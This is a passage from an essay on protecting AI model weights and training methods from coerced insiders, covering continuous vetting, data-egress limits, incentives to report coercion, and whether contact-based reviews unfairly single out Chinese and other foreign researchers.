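Repeated vetting can miss what someone does between checks. Linwei Ding's first series of uploads from Google lasted about a year. If Google had vetted him just before he began and again 13 months later, as the SL5 draft requires for its highest level, those uploads would have ended before the second check. The draft therefore adds continuous monitoring, which can lead to suspension of access between checks. It also requires staff at level 4 to give notice of travel, so an employer could remove sensitive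 material from a laptop before a trip and talk to the person afterwards.

Technical limits can protect weights even if vetting fails. The SL5 draft would physically restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, for example, copying a five-terabyte model would take 58 days of uninterrupted use of the whole connection. Together with a rule that two people must approve critical operations, such a limit would make it much harder for one coerced employee to steal a model.

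Such limits don't work on a training method that an employee can memorise. Because technical measures protect this kind of information less, vetting matters more, and a failure to predict coercion would do the most damage here. The best additional protection is to tell fewer people the whole method.

An employee under pressure also needs a good reason to report it. If she expects to lose her job and then her visa, she will probably keep quiet. Lyons proposes legal protection for Chinese researchers who report coercion and cooperate, and immigration benefits for people who expose recruitment networks. A developer could promise something smaller, such as moving the employee to other work at the same pay while it investigates. Nobody knows how many people would come forward, and some would still fear for relatives whom neither the company nor the US government could protect.

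### When foreign contacts stand in for nationality

Foreign researchers can object that a review of contacts would exclude almost as many of them as a ban based on nationality. Nearly every Chinese citizen at a US company has relatives or friends in China, and many visit them. If the developer treats "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals as a warning sign, it would flag a researcher for phoning a parent.

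Suppose 600 of the invented developer's staff use unreleased models, and 100 of those 600 are Chinese citizens. A review flags anyone who regularly travels to China or keeps in touch with people there. It flags 90 of the Chinese citizens and 50 of the other 500 staff. If everyone flagged loses access, the developer excludes almost as many Chinese citizens as it would under a formal ban on them, along with 50 other people. If a flag leads only to an interview, and the developer denies access only to those who have hidden a job or a paid relationship with a foreign state, it might exclude two or three people.

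Some of the clearance guidelines would work badly for foreign staff even with careful interviews. Officials normally use the "foreign preference" guideline to judge whether an American's actions favor another country over the United States. But it is normal for a French citizen to vote in French elections and plan to retire in Lyon. A developer adapting the guidelines would have to drop this factor for foreign staff or replace it with something more specific, such as undisclosed work for a foreign government.

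The proposal is also somewhat unclear about who would be reviewed. Khawam and Schnabel tie the depth of the review to access, but discuss it mainly as a way for foreign staff to keep their jobs. If only foreign staff had to answer questions about their contacts, the developer would still be choosing whom to investigate by nationality. It would be fairer to question everyone with the same access, as with counterintelligence searches. The developer could then count how many people of each nationality it refused and record the specific reason in each case. If one nationality had a high refusal rate and the recorded reasons were no more specific than having relatives abroad, that would be strong evidence that the review had become a bar on that nationality.

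The two objections are difficult to satisfy together. Having close relatives in a country that coerces its citizens is one of the few warning signs that an employee may come under pressure, so a review that ignored it would be less useful. But it is not evidence that the employee has done or intends anything wrong, and it is true of almost everyone from that country. A developer could use family ties to choose safeguards rather than to decide who gets access. An engineer with parents in Shanghai could work on a model through an interface that does not let her copy the weights, and sensitive operations could require a colleague's approval. She and the company could also agree in advance on what to do if someone approached her family. If the developer applied the same safeguards to everyone in that job, it would not need to ask where her parents lived.
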